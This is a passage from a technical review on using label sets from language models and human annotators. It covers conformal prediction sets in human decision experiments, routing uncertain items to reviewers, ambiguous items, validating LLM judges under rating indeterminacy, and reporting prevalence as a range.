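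Several other assumptions separate the theorem from actual labelling:

- **Fixed features.** The student learns only its final layer, whereas CanDist trains a whole network.
- **Balanced classes.** Every label is equally common, and all items in a class are equally similar to one another.
- **A linear approximation.** The proof replaces the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities with a straight line, which is accurate only when the scores are small.
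- **Exactly two labels.** Each answer contains the teacher's two most probable labels, and under the theorem's condition one of them is always correct. Prompted sets vary in size, and GPT-3.5's all-possible sets missed up to 21% of the correct labels.

The proof also treats the language model as an ordinary classifier trained on noisy labels. The proof gives a reason pairs could help, but the experiments are better evidence of how much they help.

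### Giving the set to a person

A person may know things the model doesn't, so having a person choose the final label could in principle preserve more of the gain. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 450 paid participants and three tasks. One group saw no suggestions, another saw the model's top three labels, and a third saw conformal sets, whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. The two kinds of set contained the correct label about equally often. Participants could choose a label that wasn't suggested, and they did not see the model's ranking or probabilities.

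People given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people given three labels or no suggestions. But on both text tasks, taking the model's top label would have been even more accurate.

| Task | Model's top label correct | Hit rate of conformal sets | Average set size | People with conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs, 20 labels | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | Better than the model's top label |
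| Emotions in online comments, 10 labels | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | Worse than the model's top label |
| Types of name in a sentence, 20 labels | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | Worse than the model's top label |

On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, and people with the top three labels 55.4%. To be as accurate as the model's top label, they would have had to choose correctly from 73% of the sets that contained the right emotion, but they did so for at most 64%. Showing the model's top label first might have helped, since the participants couldn't tell which suggestion the model had ranked highest.

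Conformal sets made people clearly faster only on the task with names. On the emotion task, the group without suggestions was fastest on average, although the difference could be due to chance. Reading the suggestions takes time, which may cancel out the time people save by considering fewer labels.

The sets helped most when they contained only one label. Cresswell and colleagues widened the emotion sets from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77 while keeping the same target hit rate, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. That drop is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, but it is consistent with the other results.

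Very wide sets can still be useful when the model's top choices are poor. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label images from a list of 1,000 categories. Participants saw either no predictions, the model's top prediction, its top ten or a conformal set. On ordinary, easy images, people shown sets did no better than those shown the top one or top ten, and sometimes did worse. On images altered with effects such as blur or snow, the sets had some advantage.

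In one group of ten heavily altered images, the model's top ten predictions contained the correct label for two. The conformal sets contained it for nine, but they had 91 labels on average. Participants with sets or ten predictions also took slightly longer to finish than those with one prediction or none. Few labelling tasks have 1,000 categories, and a reviewer could read every label in a list of six.

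These experiments used sets from classifiers, not sets that a language model wrote in response to a prompt. A prompted set can be too wide or too narrow for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty, so it might help people less.

### When the set leaves out the correct label

A designer also has to decide whether people may choose a label outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested both options with 2,751 people, who labelled noisy images from 16 categories. One version accepted only labels in the set, while the other added an "Other" option that led to the remaining labels.

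The strict version was more accurate across the range of useful set sizes. Participants were right 76.0% of the time on their own and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time, so participants who rejected the whole set were often rejecting good advice. This result may not hold for experts who are more accurate than the classifier.

A person who must choose from the set will be wrong whenever it leaves out the correct label. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) measures counterfactual harm, which is how often the system causes a mistake on a decision the person would have got right alone. Suppose a person would label 76 of 100 items correctly without help, and the sets omit the correct label on 10 items. If the person would have got 6 of those 10 right, the harm is 6%. Average accuracy can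 still rise if the sets prevent more than 6 of the person's 24 mistakes.

This estimate assumes that someone who picks the correct label from a wide set would also pick it from a narrower set that still contains it. Nobody can check this directly, because the same person cannot make the same decision twice under identical conditions. If the assumption holds, a researcher can limit the harm before anyone uses the system. The method is the same as calibrating sets to a hit rate, except that people must also label the known items unaided, and a miss counts only if the person labeled that item correctly. With 99 known items and a limit of 5%, the sets may have at most four such misses.

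Straitouri and colleagues found that sets caused some harm whenever they ruled out any labels. When the researchers limited harm to 1%, the set sizes that made people most accurate caused more harm than the limit allowed.

In experiments with people, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that sets can also lead to unequal outcomes across groups (*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*). Giving every group the same hit rate led to more inequality than aiming for one overall hit rate, probably because groups that are harder for the model to label then get larger sets, which help people less. Giving the groups sets of similar size led to less inequality.

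### Passing on only the doubtful items

Accepting the model's single label when it seems reliable, and having a reviewer label the rest, takes less of the reviewer's time. *CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to divide work between ChatGPT and human annotators. ChatGPT labelled each text under several differently worded prompts, and people labelled the texts on which its answers disagreed most. The paper measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. If six of seven answers are "entity" and one is "description", the entropy is 0.41. A split of four to three gives 0.68.

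Disagreement was a better guide to label quality than ChatGPT's stated confidence. On AGNews, ChatGPT stated a confidence of at least 0.8 for 94% of the texts, so its confidence did little to separate good labels from bad ones. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the more confident labels were less accurate. Dividing the work by uncertainty improved the final classifier by up to 21% compared with dividing it at random.

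The reviewer can also be a stronger model. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this in 2026 with Jev, a decision model, which returns a probability for every label instead of writing text. Jev's macro-F1, a score that gives every label equal weight, was typically 11.6 points below that of the best language model for the task, but Jev cost about a 44th as much. When Jev labelled the items it was confident about and a language model labelled the rest, the combination matched or exceeded the language model alone for a quarter to half of the cost.

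This works only if more confident labels are more likely to be correct. On the typical task, Jev was at least 90% confident on 38% of the items and labelled about 82% of those correctly. On a task about empathy in support conversations, only 38% of its confident labels were correct, about the same as always choosing the most common label. Handing off its less confident answers on that task would leave most of the mistakes uncorrected. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore recommend checking the confidence scores separately for each kind of label.

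Set answers can also show which items need review, because a set with only one label leaves the reviewer nothing to choose. But reviewing only the other items can be a poor use of the reviewer's time. The table compares choosing a label from each two-label set with choosing from the full list of labels for the same number of randomly selected TREC questions. It assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake and that sets have no more than two labels.

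| Sets | Questions reviewed | Final accuracy, choosing from the set | Final accuracy, random questions and full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, add-if-unsure | 7% | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| GPT-3.5, all-possible | 70% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, all-possible | 44% | 96.3% | 93.0% |

For GPT-3.5's all-possible sets, even random selection does better, because the reviewer can correct any question they see. Choosing from a pair may still be quicker than choosing from all six types, and much quicker than choosing from 77. GPT-4o's sets direct the reviewer to the right questions often enough to beat random selection by more than three points. A reviewer allowed to reject both labels could correct some of the remaining mistakes, but would never see the questions on which the model confidently gave a single wrong label.

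## Items with more than one defensible label

Every method of choosing one label from a set assumes that only one label is correct. This assumption fails for ambiguous items such as "What is bipolar disorder?", which careful people could label either "description" or "entity". Giving both labels is accurate for such a question and isn't a hedge. A reviewer who cuts the pair down to one label is expressing a preference, since neither label is wrong.

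An answer to an ambiguous item can be wrong because it includes an indefensible label or omits a defensible one. "Entity" alone is an incomplete answer to the bipolar disorder question, but it isn't false. Select-all questions allow the same two kinds of error.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two reasons why an item may have no single correct answer. The instruction may lack the context needed to tell what a speaker meant, or the category, such as "stereotype", may be poorly defined. Adding context or defining the category more clearly can fix these problems, but some ambiguity usually remains.

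### Scoring against one reference label

Suppose 80 of 100 questions have one correct type and 20 have two equally defensible types. For each of those 20, annotators picked one of the two at random as the reference label. A labeller that names one defensible type for every question makes no real mistakes, but it matches the reference on only about 90 questions.

A second labeller names both types for the 20 ambiguous questions and one type for the rest. Its hit rate is 100%, but if a correct pair is worth 0.65, its average utility is only 0.93, because the score treats every second label as a hedge. If the annotators had always preferred description to entity, a labeller that had learned this habit could score 1.00 with single labels, even though its answers would reveal less about the questions.

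The hit rate has the opposite weakness. If the reference label is "description", the answers "description, entity" and "description, location" both count as hits, even though "location" is not a defensible label.

In the earlier TREC results, about 35 of the 44 labels that GPT-4o added per hundred questions did not correct a miss. Some of those 35 may be second question types that a careful annotator would accept, but TREC has only one reference label per question, so we can't tell how many. A fairer test would compare each set with a reference set from people who named every label they found acceptable.

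### What a forced answer hides

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study this problem in rating tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. They focus on judging models, language models that rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. Developers usually validate a judging model by comparing its ratings with human ones, and normally both the model and the human raters must pick a single option for each item (forced choice).

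In the toxicity task, the rater's forced-choice prompt is "Select the ONE option that best applies". The alternative is "Select ALL options that could reasonably apply", which resembles the all-possible prompt.

Guerdan and colleagues model a forced answer in two steps. A rater first forms a set of acceptable options. If the set contains only one option, the rater picks it. If it contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", the rater settles on one of them with some probability. For a question with two options,

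share answering "toxic" = share accepting only "toxic" + f × share accepting both

where f is the probability that a rater who accepts both settles on "toxic". It would be 0.5 if such raters chose at random, and close to 0 if they reserved "toxic" for clear cases.

The table shows how two groups of 100 people can give the same answers when forced to choose one label for a comment, even though the sets of labels they would accept differ. The last row shows 100 replies from a judging model.

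| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Forced choice of those who accept both | Forced answer "toxic" | "Toxic" in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | None | 40% | 40% |
| Group 2 | 40 | 42 | 18 | Not toxic | 40% | 58% |
| Judging model | 40 | 42 | 18 | Toxic | 58% | 58% |

Suppose a website hides a comment when at least half of the site's readers would find "toxic" a reasonable label. It should hide this comment if its readers are like group 2 but not if they are like group 1, and we can't tell from the forced answers which group the readers resemble.

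The judging model has the same sets as group 2, but its majority answer is "toxic" and group 2's is "not toxic". A forced-choice comparison would count this as an error and would favor a model that behaved like group 1, even though that model would lead the website to the wrong decision for group 2.

Knowing f would not solve the problem. If raters who accept both options choose at random, all of these groups give 40 "toxic" answers and 60 "not toxic" answers:

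- 40 accept only "toxic", 60 accept only "not toxic" and none accept both.
- 30 accept only "toxic", 50 accept only "not toxic" and 20 accept both.
- 20 accept only "toxic", 40 accept only "not toxic" and 40 accept both.

The share of raters who accept "toxic" is 40%, 50% or 60%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers reveal which labels raters accept only when the task is fully specified, so that no rater has to choose between acceptable options. A designer can sometimes achieve this by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option, or a "tie" option when raters compare two texts.

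The model assumes that people who accept the same options for an item choose among them with the same probabilities. This may be wrong if, for example, moderators of a children's forum lean towards "toxic" and moderators of a political forum lean towards "not toxic".

For items where raters can select several options, Guerdan and colleagues propose comparing the share of people who accept each option with the share of the model's replies that include it. They square the difference for each option, add the squares and average the totals over all items. In the table, the judging model's score against group 2 is zero, the best possible score. A model that matched group 1 would score (0.40 − 0.58)² + (0.60 − 0.60)², or 0.032.

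### Choosing a judge of toxic comments

An earlier version of the paper tests five commercial models on toxicity ratings. The experiment depends on β, the probability that a rater who answers "not toxic" under forced choice would include a toxic option in a set. In group 2, β is 18/60, or 0.30. Guerdan and colleagues could estimate β for the models by using both kinds of prompt.

| Model | β |
|---|---|
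| Mistral Small | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.32 |
| Mistral Large | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.04 |

The human data contained only forced answers, so nobody knows β for the people. Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried a range of values and reconstructed the human sets for each one. If a share p of people call a comment toxic under forced choice, the share who accept "toxic" is

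p + β(1 − p)

They then measured how often each model would make the same decision as the people to allow or suppress a comment. If people accept only the option they choose (β = 0), Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best judge. If β is 0.3 or more, Mistral Small is the best. The usual validation method, which checks whether the model's most common forced answer matches the people's, selects Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every case because changing β changes the sets but not the forced answers.

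At β = 0.3, choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes the decisions 34.5% less consistent with people's decisions than choosing Mistral Small does. In the published version of the paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual methods select judges that perform up to 31% worse than those selected with sets. Neither figure is a typical loss, because the first applies to one task at one assumed value of β and the second is a maximum.

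Guerdan and colleagues argue that a β of 0.3 is plausible for people because the two models whose ratings best match human ones both have a β above 0.3. This is weak support, since their own results show that raters with similar judgments can resolve ambiguity differently. They could have settled this question by asking people for sets.

The assumed value of β matters a great deal near a cut-off. A website might suppress comments that at least half of people would accept as toxic. If β = 0, that requires at least 50% of people to call a comment toxic under forced choice, but if β = 0.3, 29% is enough, because 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.71 is just over 0.50. Even raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments when the cut-off was one half.

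That effect would be smaller in a collection with few borderline comments. For the published version, Guerdan and colleagues deliberately sampled toxicity comments on which people had disagreed. Their reconstruction also assumes that people who answered "not toxic" might accept "toxic", but not the reverse. If both are common, yet another judge could be best.

### Results on other rating tasks

The published experiments also include tasks that involve rating the quality of summaries and conversations and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models rated each item ten times with each prompt. For the fluency of summaries, β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across models, so models differ widely in how they choose an answer to the same kind of question.

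The choice of validation measure affected which model was selected on some of these tasks but not on others. On fluency, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of fluent summaries most accurately. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points. On one of the sentence tasks, a standard forced-choice measure selected the same model as the direct test.

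Forced-choice data are more useful when researchers keep the whole spread of answers. If 40 people say "toxic" and 60 say "not toxic", a majority vote records only "not toxic", but the 40/60 split shows that the comment is contested. Judges selected with the best measure based on such splits were almost as good as those selected with sets when the human β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, but the gap widened at higher values.

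Researchers who already have forced-choice ratings don't need to rate the whole dataset again. In the simulations, about 100 pairs of ratings, each a forced answer and a set for the same item, were enough to estimate how one translates into the other. Judges selected using this estimate were nearly as good as those selected with complete information about the sets. Selecting every reasonable option may take people longer than picking one, so collecting sets for only a small sample could save considerable time on a large dataset.

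### Where people and models both disagree

Ambiguity should also show up in ordinary labels, because different annotators will choose different options. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, looked for this pattern in 14 political science studies. They drew 100 texts from each study and turned each task into a yes/no question with a codebook of written rules. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers labelled the texts. The researchers worked separately and did not discuss difficult cases.

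All the language models except one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models were more likely to disagree with the researchers, and with one another, on texts the researchers disagreed about. Crowd workers also disagreed with one another on those texts, but they agreed with the researchers less often than the models did.

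A model's apparent errors will cluster on texts where a second person might have agreed with the model. Suppose a model disagrees with one person's labels on 15 of 100 texts, and a second person also rejects the first person's label on 10 of those 15. Calling the model 85% accurate would treat the first person's labels as correct even where the two people disagree. The second person's labels show that the first person's are a poor standard for those 10 texts, though they don't prove the model right.

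A text that divides both people and models may be ambiguous, or it may have one correct label that is hard for everyone to identify, as with a sentence about an obscure treaty. Nakamura and colleagues have better evidence of ambiguity. When they clarified an underspecified codebook, agreement rose among people and between people and models. A clearer codebook adds no knowledge of the subject, so at least some of the earlier disagreement must have come from the codebook itself.

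The human comparison used three people with similar training, who also wrote the study. They drafted the codebooks from published descriptions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, which may have made the rules easier for models to follow. They repeated the analysis on three studies with more detailed, original codebooks, and the main findings held.

Agreement between people and models also does little to reveal mistakes they share. If they all miss the irony in a text, they will all give it the same wrong label.

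### Reporting a range

A researcher who wants to know how common something is can leave the ambiguous items unresolved and report a range. Suppose that among 1,000 texts, 300 are clearly positive, 600 are clearly negative and 100 are ambiguous. If none of the ambiguous texts count as positive, the rate is 30%, and if all of them do, it is 40%. In general,

lowest rate = clear positives / all texts

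highest rate = (clear positives + ambiguous texts) / all texts

Two forced-choice labellers could report 32% and 39% for these texts without either making a mistake. Reporting only one of those numbers would make the result look more precise than the category allows.

Nakamura and colleagues develop bounds of this kind for later statistical analysis, so that a researcher doesn't have to assume a single true label for every text. They use disagreement among language models as the sign that a text is ambiguous, which is much cheaper than having several people read everything. The bounds are the last stage of a longer procedure:

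1. Write a clear codebook, apply it by hand to a small random sample and revise the rules that cause trouble.
2. Check that the candidate models can follow the codebook reliably.
3. Have people review texts on which the models disagree, and use these cases to improve the codebook.
4. Label the full collection and carry the remaining ambiguity into the results.

The order matters because a better rule narrows the range. If a revised codebook settles 70 of the 100 ambiguous texts, 20 as positive and 50 as negative, the range shrinks from 30–40% to 32–35%.

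Ranges widen quickly when rates are compared. Suppose one newspaper has 300 clear positives and 100 ambiguous texts out of 1,000, for a range of 30% to 40%, and another has 200 clear positives and 150 ambiguous texts out of 1,000, for a range of 20% to 35%. The first newspaper's rate could be anywhere from 5 points lower to 20 points higher than the second's. Counting every ambiguous text as positive puts the first newspaper 5 points higher, and counting none puts it 10 points higher, so it has the higher rate either way. But a rule that counted only sarcasm among ambiguous texts could reverse the order if the second newspaper's ambiguous texts were mostly sarcastic and the first's were mostly indirect criticism.

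The range does not include sampling error. If the 1,000 texts are a random sample from a much larger collection, the usual 95% margin is about 3 points at each end, which widens the range to roughly 27–43%.

The reported range also depends on finding the ambiguous texts. If 20 of the 600 apparently clear negatives are really positive, the correct range is 32–42%, and the lower end of the reported range is too low. Looking for disagreement among forced-choice models can also miss ambiguous texts. If every model accepts both "yes" and "no" but answers "no" when forced to choose, their answers agree perfectly. The differences in β between models make this less likely, but models from the same developer may tend to make similar choices.

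A set prompt could catch some of these cases by letting a model answer "yes, no". It needs only one call per text, whereas comparing forced answers needs several models. But a model may name both labels because it doesn't understand the text, which would make the range wider than the ambiguity justifies. A researcher could compare the two methods by checking which better predicts the texts where people select both options.

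### Separating ambiguity from a lack of knowledge

A set of labels looks the same whether the model is unsure or the item is ambiguous, but the two cases need different remedies. If a model returns "description, human" for "Who was Galileo?", an expert or a stronger model may be able to choose the right label from the TREC rules. Choosing between "description" and "entity" for "What is bipolar disorder?" requires a new decision about the rules.

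Asking for all reasonable options does not fully separate an item's ambiguity from the model's uncertainty. An unsure model may include a label because it cannot rule it out, and an overconfident one may leave out a label that people would accept. Guerdan and colleagues' β has the same limitation, because it measures how a model's sets differ from its forced answers but not why they differ.

The prompt could instead include two questions, such as "Which labels could a careful annotator defend under these rules?" and "How likely is it that your list is wrong?" For the bipolar disorder question, a good model would list two labels and give a low chance of error. For Galileo, a model that failed to recall the rule might list one label and give a high chance of error. This wording is only a proposal, and the stated chance of error should not be relied on, given Wang, Ni and colleagues' results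 on questions with several correct answers.

A more practical test is to have the model label an item twice, once with the short list of types in the prompt and once with the full written rules. If the set shrinks to the correct label when an existing rule is added, the model probably lacked information about the scheme. If the set shrinks only after the researcher writes a new rule, the original scheme was ambiguous. If the set never shrinks, either cause is still possible, since the model might be unable to apply the rule.

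To check all of these methods, a researcher could ask several people to select every reasonable label for about 100 randomly chosen items, then compare their sets with the model's. Labels that both people and the model include are probably defensible. Labels that only the model includes are more likely to reflect the model's uncertainty, although people can also overlook reasonable labels. The researcher could then estimate how much of the average set size comes from defensible labels and how much from the model's uncertainty, even if the cause remained unclear for any single item.
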